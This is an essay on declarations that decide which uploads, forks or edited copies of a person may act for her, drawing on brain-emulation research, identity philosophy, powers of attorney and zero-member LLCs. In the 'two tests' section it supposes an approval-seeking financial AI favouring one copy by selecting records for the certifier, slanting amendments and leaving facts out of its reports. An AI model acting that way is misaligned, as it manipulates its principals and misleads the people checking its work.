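# Advance declarations of which copies of a person hold that person's authority

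## What such a declaration is and who would write one

An advance declaration of authority over copies is a document in which a person states, before anyone has copied them, which later versions of themselves may act in their name. Acting in their name covers giving instructions that others will follow, holding and spending the person's property, and directing any AI system that works for them. The most similar familiar documents are the will and the power of attorney (a document by which one person authorises another to act for them), which are used when their author has died, is abroad, or can no longer decide. A declaration about copies is instead used when there are several people who each remember signing it and can argue about it.

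The person who signs the declaration is its *maker*. The terms *principal* and *agent* come from the law of agency. An agent, who may be a human or an AI, acts on behalf of a principal, whose instructions have authority. An agent can usually tell easily who the principal is, because only one living person has the right face, memories and signature.

### Ada and her copies

Ada is an invented 58-year-old whose money and affairs are managed by an AI. It pays her bills, moves her savings between accounts, renews her insurance and answers her post. Ada is the principal and the AI is her agent. She signs a declaration. Some years later, while the biological Ada is still alive, a company produces a working software version of her mind. The company then starts a second instance of the same software, and the two instances have separate experiences from then on. Later still, a clinic makes another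 copy and removes the dread of poverty that Ada has had since childhood.

All four write to the AI on the same morning. The biological Ada wants it to sell her shares and pay off the mortgage. Her software version tells it to keep the shares, since the dividends pay for the servers she runs on. The second instance asks for half of everything. The copy from the clinic, who is no longer troubled by risk, orders it to put the savings into a single start-up. Each of them knows the passwords and remembers the same first day at school, so the AI can't use a bank's identity checks to decide whose instructions to follow.

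A *copy* is any later version of the maker produced by copying, so three of these four are copies. An *upload* is a working software version of a person's mind, made from their brain or from data about them. A *fork* is one of two or more versions that run at the same time and share a past. By this definition, Ada's upload and the second instance are forks of each other, and people would call the second one "the fork" only because it started later. If the company restarted both from backups after a crash, it might need its own logs to tell them apart. A declaration that gives authority to "my first upload" therefore depends on somebody keeping those logs.

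An *edited copy* is a copy whose memories, values or abilities someone deliberately changed. Ordinary ageing does not count as editing, even though the biological Ada's views at 70 will have drifted from those she held at 58. The person who makes the changes need not be Ada. JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 commentary by the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, draws on the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company turns dying people into data and executable code. Their treatment afterwards depends on the membership plan, and the living account holders who pay the fees can freeze, alter or delete them. The series is satire, but its technical premise, that whoever controls the machine can change the software on it, is sound enough.

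### The questions Ada has to answer

Ada has four things to settle before she signs.

1. *Who qualifies?* She could admit every copy with her memories, or only unedited ones, or only the biological Ada for as long as she lives. She also has to say how much editing is too much. Repairing a damaged memory and removing a lifelong fear are both edits.
2. *Who decides whether a particular copy qualifies?* The person or body with this job is the *certifier*. It might be a lawyer, a panel, a laboratory or the AI itself. If Ada names nobody, the decision falls in practice to whoever handles the next instruction, and in her case that is the AI.
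3. *When does authority pass?* It could pass on the day an upload first runs, or when the biological Ada dies, or when she can no longer decide for herself. She must also say whether two versions can hold it together, and what the AI should do while they disagree.
4. *Who may change the rules?* The Ada who signs can hardly foresee what copying will be like. Somebody will want to amend the document, and every copy will have an opinion on who that should be.

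The terms of such a declaration depend on one another. A careful definition of which copy qualifies is of little use if a copy that doesn't qualify can dismiss the certifier, and a late date for the transfer of authority achieves nothing if the upload can change the date.

### How close anyone is to an upload

The definition of an upload given above is deliberately broad because people already use the word for quite different things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two of them. A *simulation* matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs, by whatever means. An *emulation* does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a large language model trained on a person's diary, which can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about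 a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a model trained on thirty years of Ada's letters could instruct her AI in a convincing voice without having any information she never wrote down.

The term *mindclone* is looser still. Martine Rothblatt, a futurist and biotech executive, uses it for a conscious software version of a living or dead person. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), an *MIT Technology Review* article, lists the status of mindclones as "available in unconscious formats". The available versions therefore lack consciousness, the feature that was supposed to distinguish mindclones from ordinary chatbots.

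A dispute over a fruit fly shows why the meaning of "uploaded" matters. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that his start-up, Eon Systems, had combined a fly's *connectome* (the complete map of its neurons and their connections) with a simple model of how a neuron fires, and used the result to control a simulated body. He put its behavioural accuracy at 91%. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука later examined what the team had measured and what it had assumed in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). According to the article, the underlying brain model takes only the wiring and the number of contacts between cells from the map. Software predicted the type of each synapse from images, and every neuron has the same firing threshold because nobody can measure all 139,255 individually. The model is still real science because it made testable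 predictions about which cells would make a fly extend its proboscis at the taste of sugar. When researchers activated the predicted cells in living flies, some of the predictions held and some failed.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, objected that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the simulated body, and that the brain model merely switched them on and off. With a body like that, even a random signal could produce behavior that looks like a fly's. The foundation also asked whether the software carried an individual's specific memories or synaptic weights, and held that without them it is a generic model, not an upload. This second objection is the one that matters for a declaration, because a generic human brain running on a server, however faithful to human brains in general, would have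 no better claim to Ada's savings than a stranger has.

No human upload exists, and as of late 2026 nobody has the data to attempt one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that there is no synapse-level map of the human brain. The largest piece of human tissue imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and in the original release experts had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The largest brain map of any kind, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced on 3 September 2026, is of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord against some 86 billion in a human brain. Having a map is also not enough to emulate a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a well-established wiring diagram, and computer models built on it reproduce a few of the worm's behaviours, but scientists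 have failed to emulate its brain activity, as the MIT researcher Davy Deng points out in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Some simulations do have as many neurons as a human brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues count them as tests of supercomputer capacity. One of them, with 86 billion simplified neurons, ran at least 65 times slower than real time, and its builders had to estimate the connections from brain scans.

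Forecasts for brain emulation differ, mostly by decades rather than centuries. The McGovern Institute cites an estimate that a map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, whose author spent a year on a 175-page report about emulation, is more hopeful. It suggests that new methods of enlarging tissue, colouring neurons and tracing them with AI could produce the mouse map in about five years for $100 million, and it expects a human brain on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain twenty years away. All of these forecasts come from people who work in the field or want to see it funded, which is a reason to think the dates are on the early side. They also don't cover when a particular person's brain could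 be emulated, and Ada needs an emulation of her own.

### Who would write one

If the forecasts are roughly right, a woman of 58 may well die before anyone can upload her. The methods now in use also could not leave a biological Ada to disagree with her upload, because mapping a brain at the level of synapses means fixing it chemically and cutting it into slices. Somebody in her position today would more plausibly have her brain preserved in the hope of being uploaded later. The American company Nectome works on this, combining chemical fixation with cold storage. According to Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?*, the procedure aims to keep the physical information that a later reconstruction might need, not to keep the brain working. A client who relies on it has to write her instructions decades ahead, and she will not be there to explain what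 she meant.

The other way to make a software Ada is to build it from data about her, which leaves her alive. An early and very crude example of something similar appeared in December 2026. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reports that the San Francisco start-up Exin connected Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to a living mouse for three nights. The AI chose images and sounds, predicted the animal's response, compared the prediction with the recorded brain and muscle signals, and corrected its model. It did this 2,185 times on the third night alone. The company's chief executive says the predictions improved each night, but admits that single brain events and unfamiliar stimuli remain hard to predict. The experiment involved only one mouse, there is no peer-reviewed paper, and the result would be a simulation at best by the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues. Still, the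 first software to claim a living person's authority will probably be a model of this kind, which behaves like the person but has completely different inner workings, and this is the kind of claim that a declaration signed today will most likely have to cover.

Three groups of people already write documents that cover part of what such a declaration would cover. People arranging cryopreservation set up revival trusts, which hold assets for them until they are revived. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes one estate planner who makes each client define revival (some accept a computer upload) and another who appoints an outsider to decide whether it has happened. People who license digital replicas of themselves, such as actors, sign contracts on who may use their voice and likeness and for what. People planning for dementia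 write advance directives, which are instructions they leave while competent for a time when they can no longer decide.

Like the cryonics client, Ada has to define a future person she cannot describe in detail, and like the actor, she has to control software that passes for her. As with the person facing dementia, whoever lives under her document may not want what she wanted. Her document also has to handle several claimants at once, all competent and each with her memories, which the other documents usually don't.

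### Two tests for any declaration

The first question about any arrangement Ada might choose is whether it binds her later selves. The upload and the fork can each argue, with some justification, that the signature is their own and that they withdraw it. If any version can revoke the declaration, it will be worthless in a dispute between versions, which is what it was written to settle. But if none can, people who have lived for years as copies will be bound by a decision Ada made at 58, before she had ever met one.

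The other test is whether the declaration holds when an AI has reason to distort it. Ada's AI has to apply the document every time an instruction arrives, to decide whom it works for. Suppose its developers trained it to earn its principal's approval. The edited copy, who has stopped worrying about money, will approve trades that the biological Ada would refuse, so the AI has a reason to favor her. It could do so in many small ways, such as choosing which records reach the certifier, wording an amendment so that Ada is likely to sign it, or leaving out of its report that the edited copy once forgot her sister's name. The declaration passes if the AI cannot do these things or gains nothing by doing them.

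## Deciding what to settle: identity or only authority

Ada could write either "This copy is me" or "This copy may act for me" in her declaration. The first is a claim about identity. If banks, courts and relatives accepted it, the upload would own her house, owe her mortgage, be a sister to her sister, and count as having signed the declaration. The second is a grant of authority, which gives the copy only the powers Ada lists and leaves open whether the copy is Ada.

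Anyone who shares Rothblatt's view that a person and her mindclone have a single identity will want the declaration to include the identity claim. That is an odd thing to declare, because people don't normally become somebody by signing a document. But several philosophers have argued that persons partly determine their own identity, and their arguments are the best support for such a declaration.

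### Whether Ada can make a copy her

Robert Nozick gave one of these arguments in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses* (Cooper, 2008) explains that the argument starts from a theory of how anything lasts through time. A later thing is the same as an earlier one if it is the earlier thing's *closest continuer*, meaning that it continues the earlier thing more closely than any rival does. Closeness has several dimensions, each of which has a weight. For a ship, the dimensions might be its planks and its structure. Suppose sailors replace every plank at sea while somebody ashore rebuilds the ship from the old ones. If planks and structure have equal weight, the two ships tie, and neither is the original.

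Nozick thought that each person sets the weights for her own identity, whereas the people who use the word "ship" set the weights for ships. On his account, a self comes into existence in an act of referring to itself, then adds dimensions, drops others and changes the weights throughout its life. He called this self-synthesis. A declaration would be a natural place for Ada to record her weights. If she gave nearly all the weight to memory and temperament and very little to her body, an upload could be her closest continuer after she died. While she is alive, the biological Ada has both the body and the memories, so she will be the closest continuer on almost any weighting.

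Two forks started from the same scan would tie, like the ships. Nozick didn't regard this as equivalent to death. Ada could look at both through what he called Platonic glasses and see them as the nearest available realisations of herself, even though neither is strictly identical to her. That may comfort her, but it doesn't tell her AI which fork to obey. Nozick also treated an earlier act of self-synthesis as a precedent that later ones may depart from, so Ada's weights at 58 can't stop the edited copy from deciding at 75 that fearfulness never mattered much to who she was.

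David Kovacs, in *Self-made People* (2016), starts from a puzzle about the word "I". Ada's chair holds the whole of Ada, and it also holds the part of her that is everything except her nose. That part contains her brain, so presumably it thinks whatever she thinks. The puzzle is why Ada's statement "I have a nose" is a true one about the whole woman and not a false one about that part. Kovacs answers that "I" works rather like "here". Someone who says "the cup is here" can decide, within limits, how much of the room "here" covers. Similarly, "I" refers to whichever candidate makes most of the speaker's beliefs about herself true.

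In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs applies the idea to survival. At any moment, many overlapping candidates for being Ada share her brain, and they have different futures. If a surgeon removed her cerebrum, for instance, one candidate would go with it and another would stay with the rest of her body. Ada's beliefs determine which candidate she is. If she dreads death but thinks nothing bad happens to the *Star Trek* characters who step into the transporter, a candidate that would survive transportation fits her beliefs better than one that wouldn't.

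On this theory, a signature is evidence of one belief among many. Kovacs looks for the largest consistent set of a person's beliefs about herself, and gives more weight to beliefs that many others depend on. Suppose Ada declares that her upload will be her, but is terrified of the scanner and says goodbye to her sister the night before the scan. Her beliefs as a whole may then describe something that dies in the scanner. Kovacs also leaves out beliefs that rest on misleading evidence, so a belief she got from an upload company's false brochure wouldn't count.

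Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, make identity depend more radically on people's attitudes. They hold that a person exists only where a conscious being has certain practices, which include taking blame and credit, passing on property and, above all, caring in advance about some future being as oneself. In their view, a human organism without this self-concern would not be a person, just as land and its inhabitants would not be a nation without conventions.

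Most of the practices are settled. People have this special concern for a future being who continues both their body and their mind, and don't have it for one who continues neither. When a future being continues only one of the two, existing practice doesn't settle the matter, and people have to choose a new practice. An upload is such a case, so Ada's declaration could make a difference. But signing it would do little by itself. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine a law under which brown-haired people are not persons. Nobody would vanish when it took effect. Brown-haired people would stop being persons only if they gradually lost all concern for their own futures, and that would probably take massive interference. Ada's AI has four letters to answer and can't wait for a practice to form.

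The obvious objection to all three theories is that nobody survives by declaring an arbitrary object to be them. If Ada signs a paper identifying herself with the oak in her garden and then drives off a cliff, she does not survive as the oak. Merricks (2001) argues in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time* that people can decide what a sentence means, but that this does not change whether what it used to mean is true. If everyone agreed to use "Zeus exists" to mean that one and one make two, the sentence would be true, but Zeus still would not exist.

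Defenders reply that attitudes make a difference only among candidates that already qualify. Kovacs requires a candidate to contain the parts that do the thinking, which excludes oaks, corpses and other people. He also limits how much physical or psychological discontinuity a candidate may have. According to Cooper, Nozick's self can't define itself as a number. For Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, the settled practices exclude anything that continues neither body nor mind.

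This answers the objection about the oak, but it doesn't help Ada much. Any standard loose enough to admit her upload will also admit the second instance, and probably the edited copy. A strict standard may admit no uploads. Kovacs's own version, for example, ties "I" to the cerebrum in which the beliefs occur, and an upload has no cerebrum. He allows, though, that others may draw the line elsewhere.

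A more serious problem is that each copy has beliefs of its own. Kovacs describes a man who has ordinary memories going back forty years but thinks he began only twenty years ago, as the continuation of an earlier person. Kovacs accepts that this man would be right about himself. An upload that thinks "I began on Tuesday" could be right in the same way, whatever Ada signed. If persons make themselves, Ada can't do that for her copies.

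It is also unclear what Ada would gain. On Kovacs's view, the candidates and their various futures exist whatever she believes, and her beliefs only settle which candidate "I" refers to. That matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to get into the scanner. But a bank needs to know whose orders to follow, and a rule could specify that directly. *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* distinguishes the metaphysical question of what persons are and how they persist from the practical question of how to distribute blame, property and compensation over time. In theory, the answers could pick out different beings. Ada has far more control over the practical question, at least for her own property.

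### Giving authority and leaving identity open

The case for a declaration of authority alone has five steps.

1. An agent need not be the same person as her principal. Ada's solicitor is not Ada, and neither is the AI that pays her bills.
2. An agent's act counts as the principal's because of a grant of authority, made under rules the law accepts. Resemblance is neither needed nor enough. If Ada had an identical twin, the twin could not sell her shares.
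3. A grant can pick out its holder by facts that people can check, such as "the first instance started from my scan of 3 May, so long as nobody has edited it".
4. To check those facts someone needs logs and witnesses, and perhaps an expert on editing, but not a theory of personal identity.
5. People who disagree about whether the upload is Ada can therefore agree on whether it may sell her shares.

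Most depends on step 2. The grant has to remain valid after Ada dies or loses the ability to decide, and the law has to allow its holder to hold powers. Neither is guaranteed, and both depend on the legal instrument she uses. But these are ordinary legal difficulties that would still need solving even if the question of identity were answered. Estate lawyers already write revival trusts even though they disagree about whether a revived client would be the same person.

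One small arrangement of this kind has already been carried out. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) describes DigiDan, a chatbot that Strasser and other researchers made by training the language model GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers to philosophical questions from his own, and people without philosophical training did no better than chance. Dennett consented to the replica on the conditions that no third party would get access to it and that it would not outlive him. After he died, the researchers deleted it. Dennett regarded such replicas as counterfeits, whereas Karpus and Strasser argue that some could be extensions of a person. They could agree on when to delete DigiDan without resolving that disagreement. Unlike DigiDan, though, an upload might make claims of its own.

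Ada may feel that if she settles only authority, she gives up what she wanted from an upload. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that identity is not what matters in survival. In his best-known example, a machine scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an exact replica elsewhere. Parfit considered this about as good as ordinary survival. Now suppose the machine builds two replicas. They are two people, so they can't both be the traveller, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. There is also no reason to pick one over the other. Yet each has all the memories, plans and affections that would have made it a satisfactory continuation if the other had never existed.

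Parfit concluded that what matters is relation R, which consists of direct psychological links, such as a memory or an intention that persists, and overlapping chains of such links. If he is right, Ada can hope that her upload flourishes, and spend money to help it, without claiming to be it. Someone who wants to wake up herself, rather than have a person very like her wake up, will probably find this cold. Parfit was also writing about what people have reason to care about, not about who may spend their savings. Ada may still give everything to either the upload or the second instance, even though both are related to her in the same way.

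Relation R comes in degrees, so Karpus and Strasser describe replicas as partial extensions of a person. A replica that carried everything in Ada's psychology would extend her almost completely. A chatbot with no experiences might extend a "sliver" of her, if psychological connection doesn't require consciousness. If it does require consciousness, the chatbot doesn't extend her at all, but it can still pass her beliefs on to other people, much as a book does. They leave open whether consciousness is required, and they admit that their conclusions may seem "bonkers", since by the same reasoning slivers of any influential writer survive in the readers he persuades.

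That admission shows why a psychological connection can't itself confer authority. Thousands of people have taken on some of Parfit's beliefs, but that gave none of them the right to act for him. The degree of connection could still help Ada decide how much to delegate. She might let a model trained on her letters answer her post but not sell her house. Karpus and Strasser recommend that a replica disclose how strongly it is connected to its original, but concede that this will be hard to determine.

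English law has long had a way to pass powers from one person to another without treating them as the same person. A *corporation sole* is an office that the law treats as a legal person and that one human being holds at a time. Examples include the Crown and the office of a Church of England bishop. Land that a bishop holds as bishop passes to the next bishop rather than to his children, while his own car and furniture pass under his will.

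Ada could think of "Ada's office" in this way, with the shares and the right to instruct the AI belonging to whoever occupies it. She can't create a corporation sole by signing a declaration, because that takes legislation, a royal charter or long custom, so she would have to imitate one by other means. She would also have to plan for vacancies and rival successors. English lawyers used to say that between one parson and the next the freehold of the church was in abeyance, with no living owner. From 1378 two men claimed to be pope, and from 1409 three did, each supported by cardinals, until a church council ended the dispute in 1417. Ada's forks could produce a similar dispute within hours, so her rule of succession needs a tiebreaker.

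### What doesn't pass with the office

The law treats some acts, such as voting, marrying and making a will, as too personal for an agent to perform under a general grant of authority. Britain and France let a voter appoint a proxy, but under special electoral rules, and the proxy casts the voter's one vote. Montana lets stand-ins represent both bride and groom at a wedding, but the marriage is between the bride and groom. In common-law countries an agent generally can't make the principal's will, although an English court can approve one for somebody who has lost the capacity to make it. An upload that held only Ada's authority could therefore run her affairs for years without being able to vote as her, marry as her or leave her house to anyone. A declaration of identity at least addresses a registrar's concern about who is standing in front of him, but he doesn't have to believe it.

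Debts follow the person too. Ada's bank lent money to her, and she can't transfer the debt to someone else without the bank's consent. If she moves her shares into an arrangement for her copies without providing for the mortgage, it will look like an attempt to cheat the bank, and courts can often undo such transfers. The sensible course is to require the holder of the office to pay her debts first.

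An annuity that pays Ada an income for life raises the opposite difficulty. If the upload is Ada and lives as long as the servers run, the insurer owes her payments for centuries on a contract it priced for a human lifespan, and it would go to court. If the upload only holds her authority, it can collect the payments until the biological Ada dies.

Punishment is harder. Suppose Ada committed a fraud at 57, and her upload, started after her death, remembers planning it. A bishop doesn't go to prison for his predecessor's crimes, so by analogy the upload wouldn't go to prison for Ada's, although it may have to return the money. Many people would find that intolerable, particularly if the upload still approved of the fraud.

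Making identity depend on attitudes has a strange result. Kovacs considers a criminal who sincerely comes to believe that he never committed his crime. If he still hides from the police and feels that he owes his victims something, he is the criminal and is deceiving himself. If he goes to the police as a witness, offering memories of what he believes was someone else's crime, he may really be a different person. Kovacs thinks such complete disownment is far-fetched. It would be less far-fetched for an upload, which can point to the date it was switched on.

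The original can also be responsible for what a copy does. Karpus and Strasser argue that people who claim ownership of what their replicas produce must accept responsibility for its effects, at least if they consented to the replica. They suggest that this responsibility might come in degrees, and they find it rather repugnant to blame someone for a replica she never agreed to, however closely it resembles her. Ada's position is clearer under a grant of authority, because she chose the agent and can expect to answer for what it does within the powers she gave it.

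### Two instructions for Ada's AI

The difference matters most in the instruction Ada leaves for her AI. A version based on identity might read:

> Serve Ada. Treat as Ada any later version of her who is the same person as the woman who signed this.

A version based on authority might read:

> Serve whoever holds Ada's office. The biological Ada holds it while she is alive and able to decide. After that, it passes to the first unedited upload the certifier approves. Only one version can hold it at a time. While nobody holds it, pay the bills and sell nothing.

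In the four letters, the biological Ada wants her shares sold to pay off the mortgage, and each copy wants something else. An AI told to serve Ada must first decide who she is. If it thinks that a person is her body, it sells the shares. If it thinks that psychological continuity is enough, it has at least three principals with incompatible orders. If it asks each of the four whether she is Ada, all of them may well say yes. It could split the money four ways, which nobody asked for, or do nothing while the mortgage interest mounts. In effect, it picks its principal by picking a theory, and it could cite a respectable philosopher for any choice. An AI that gains from the edited copy's approval has an incentive to accept the psychological theories.

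An AI with the office instruction sells the shares, pays off the mortgage and tells the other three that they don't hold the office. When the biological Ada dies, it pays the bills and waits for the certifier. The upload then takes over, but by that time the AI has already sold the shares. The second instance still gets nothing, although by any psychological measure it has as good a claim to be Ada as the upload. It can fairly call that harsh, but the AI read the instruction correctly.

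The office instruction also goes wrong on medical care. Suppose the biological Ada survives a stroke but can no longer make decisions, and the office passes to the upload. A surgeon asks the AI whether to operate. If the AI forwards the question to the upload, consent comes from someone who does not live in Ada's body and might prefer to spend the money on its own servers. The office should therefore not cover her medical care, and Ada needs a separate clause that refers to her living body and names someone to make her medical decisions.

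The word "serve" is also ambiguous, since it can mean obeying somebody or looking after her interests. A bishop holds his powers for the good of the church, but it isn't clear whose good Ada's powers would be held for. If they are for the holder's own benefit, the upload may spend everything on itself. If Ada writes "for Ada's benefit" instead, the AI has to work out who Ada is after all. She can avoid this by listing purposes that someone can check, such as nursing care for the biological Ada, an income for her sister and a fixed sum to keep each copy running. She will forget some things, and for those the AI will have only the holder's word.

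## Using a power of attorney or a company

Ada's instruction about her office specifies whom her AI should obey, but it gives nobody a right that a bank has to respect. For that she needs a legal instrument, and the obvious candidate is a power of attorney. It is cheap, doesn't require a court, and already lets one person sell another's shares.

### How a power of attorney works

Power of attorney law in the United States varies by state, but many states have adopted some version of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). It comes from a body of lawyers that writes model statutes, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). Under the Act, a principal must be an individual, but an agent must only be a "person", which covers individuals, corporations, trusts, limited liability companies and "any other legal or commercial entity".

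A power of attorney is *durable* if it stays in force after the principal loses the ability to manage her affairs. An earlier model act required her to write this into the document. The 2006 Act makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise, on the assumption that most people want a power of attorney partly to avoid needing a court-appointed guardian. The Act also treats a principal as incapacitated if she is missing, in prison or stranded abroad.

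Most powers take effect when signed. A *springing* power waits for a date or event that the principal chooses. She can name somebody, much like Ada's certifier, to confirm in writing that the event has happened. If the event is her own incapacity and the named person is unavailable, a doctor can decide instead. The Act has no such fallback for other events. If Ada's power begins when "an unedited upload of me has run for thirty days" and her certifier has died by then, it is unclear who can start it.

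NCCUSL is unenthusiastic about springing powers because it thinks an agent who can be trusted later can be trusted now. Most clients seem to agree. In a national survey, 61% of lawyers said their clients preferred immediate powers, while 23% said their clients preferred springing ones. But Ada can't judge the trustworthiness of an agent who doesn't exist yet, so she has a better reason than most clients to use a springing power.

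The agent has three duties that the document cannot remove. It must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as it knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. It must also act in good faith and stay within the powers she granted. Other duties apply unless the document changes them, including acting loyally for her benefit, avoiding conflicts of interest and keeping records. An upload that kept Ada's shares because the dividends paid for its servers would probably breach the duty of loyalty, unless she had written that she wanted this. By default, the Act also bars agents from giving themselves the principal's property, unless they are her spouse, ancestors or descendants. The Act dates from 2006 and does not address whether an upload is a descendant.

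All this is useless if banks turn the agent away. In the same survey, 63% of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting powers accepted, and another 17% reported frequent difficulty. The Act therefore protects anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith without actually knowing that it is forged or revoked. A bank can ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, and can ask for a lawyer's opinion on the law. In one of the two versions that states can choose between, the bank has seven business days to either accept a notarised power or make such a request, and a court can force it to accept if it refuses without a valid reason. However, a good-faith belief that the agent lacks authority is a valid reason, and a clerk who receives instructions from an upload could easily form that belief.

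England's equivalent is the lasting power of attorney, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. Nobody can use one until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it, and an independent person must first certify that the maker understands it and is not under pressure. Agents who share a power must act together unless the document says otherwise, whereas under the American Act each can act alone. The English rules on who can serve are narrower. An agent for property must be either a trust corporation or an individual aged 18 or over, and an upload activated less than 18 years ago might not qualify as either.

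### Ada's death and the second document

Suppose the scanner kills Ada. Her power of attorney then ends, because in both England and America death terminates even a durable one. Her property now belongs to her estate, and an executor takes charge of it. A springing power that begins "when I am dead and my upload is running" doesn't help, because her death would end it before it took effect. No power of attorney can therefore carry out the clause in Ada's instruction that passes her office to an upload at her death.

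As a small exception, an agent who doesn't know that the principal has died can still bind her estate by acting in good faith. The upload probably doesn't qualify, since it presumably remembers going in to be scanned and can infer that she died. A bank that doesn't know of the death can also rely on the document, but this protects the bank and not the agent. In Minnesota, an agent who signs while knowing that the power has terminated is liable for triple damages, according to the notes in the Minnesota State Bar Association's *Annotated Common Law Power of Attorney Form*.

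The common law also generally lets a power survive death if it secures the agent's own interest, such as a lender's power to sell collateral. Ada could try to present the upload's authority as security for a debt she owes it, but the debt would have to be real, and the upload would have to be legally capable of being a creditor.

If Ada survives the scan, her power of attorney stays in force, but if the upload doesn't count as a "person", a document that names it appoints nobody. Some states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Even without such laws, the starting point is unfavourable, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, Ada's AI is legally a tool, and is her agent only in the everyday sense. When she dies, it has nobody to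 act for until her executor starts using it.

While Ada is alive, she can get round this by appointing her solicitor as agent and writing in the power of attorney that she expects him to follow the upload's advice on investments. Her known expectations bind him, so the upload has real influence even though a human signs everything.

Suppose the law does accept uploads as agents, and Ada signs a power of attorney naming her upload in March and another naming the second instance in June. Under the Act, the June document doesn't cancel the March one unless it says so. This rule is sensible for ordinary people, who may want one agent to run everything and another to close a single house sale. The position can be less clear elsewhere. The Minnesota State Bar Association's annotator reports that some lawyers think a new power revokes the old one. He finds no authority that prevents a person from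 having several, and believes the later one takes priority if they conflict. He prefers to put an express revocation at the top of the form.

Without that sentence, both copies hold valid documents. Taking the document back from one achieves little, because a photocopy has the same effect as the original. A bank counts as knowing about a problem only if the employee handling the transaction knows. One clerk could sell Ada's shares for the upload on Monday, another could mortgage her house for the second instance on Tuesday, and the bank could escape liability for both transactions.

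A single document can cause the same trouble if it appoints "my upload" and two instances fit the description. If a court treated them as coagents, each could act without the other. NCCUSL warns that coagents may use their powers to fight over an incapacitated principal and her property, and recommends naming one agent, with successors in a fixed order. Ada should identify one instance by its log entry, name the others as successors in order, and expressly revoke all earlier powers of attorney. If a dispute still arises, the bank can ask a court to interpret the document, but Ada's AI can't because it isn't a person either.

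### The copy as a document

In his master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *The Use of “Uploaded Mind” Personality Constructs for Declarations of Intent*, Kauppi (2021) avoids the question of who can be an agent by arguing that the copy needn't be one. He concludes that under Finnish law a person can enter into legal relationships through a computer model of her mind, without doing anything herself at the time, unless the law requires a handwritten signature, witnesses or a non-electronic form.

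Kauppi's argument starts from freedom of contract, under which people may make agreements in any way the law doesn't rule out. Vending machines and programs that buy shares already make contracts for their owners, within limits the owners have set. A model of Ada's mind has far more possible outputs, but he thinks the legal principle is the same. Ada expresses her intent when she adopts the system, and the model fills in the details later. He calls the model an "interactive document", which, like a will, doesn't need to be a person.

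Thomas Hoffmann, who supervised the thesis, has argued the opposite. He thinks someone who only sets the parameters doesn't make the decision, so there is no declaration of intent. The dispute is over how much a person has to foresee. The owner of a vending machine knows the price of every can in it, but a model's user may not foresee the contracts it makes. In Kauppi's example, a model detects that its user is short of money and has rent due, so it takes out an expensive loan and pays the rent. The model has no record of the user's agreement to renovate the landlord's summer cottage instead of paying. Half a year later, the lender asks for its money and interest. Kauppi concedes that a court might refuse to enforce such a disproportionate bargain, and recommends building models with strict limits on the kind and size of decisions they can make.

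Even if he is right, the argument doesn't cover everything Ada needs. A Finnish will requires a handwritten signature and two witnesses present together, so the model can't make one. On Kauppi's account, a power of attorney also needs the principal's own signature, so the model can't appoint anybody else. He compares an outdated scan to an outdated will, since both remain in force until their maker replaces them. But a will has effect after its maker's death because a statute provides for it, subject to signing and witnessing requirements that the model can't meet.

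Kauppi also insists that the model must not learn, because a copy that develops will diverge from its original almost at once. That excludes the upload Ada hopes for, which would have years of its own experience, so its wishes would become weaker and weaker evidence of hers. His theory suits a frozen model trained on her letters much better, particularly if she is alive to update it every year. He denies such a model any rights because it has never been alive, a claim that an upload would presumably dispute in its own case.

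### A company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of business that can own property, make contracts and sue. Its owners are its *members*, and an *operating agreement* sets out how it runs. An LLC is a "person" under the power of attorney Act, so Ada could name one as her agent and let the upload control it, but the power would still end when she died. Transferring the shares to the company during her lifetime makes more sense, because the company would then own them and would continue to exist after her death.

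That leaves the question of who controls the company afterwards. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that the answer could be software, with no human members at all. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) gives the technique in four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
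2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular software system determines.
3. She transfers to the company the equipment and intellectual property the system needs.
4. She leaves, and the company has no members.

The software never becomes a legal person. The agreement has legal force, and it refers to the software's output as a lease might refer to a price index. Bayern requires only that others can verify the output, so the system can be as simple or as intelligent as the founder likes. Ada could add her savings at step 3 and copy her office instruction into the agreement almost word for word. As with any grant of authority, others would only have to check that an order came from the instance the agreement describes.

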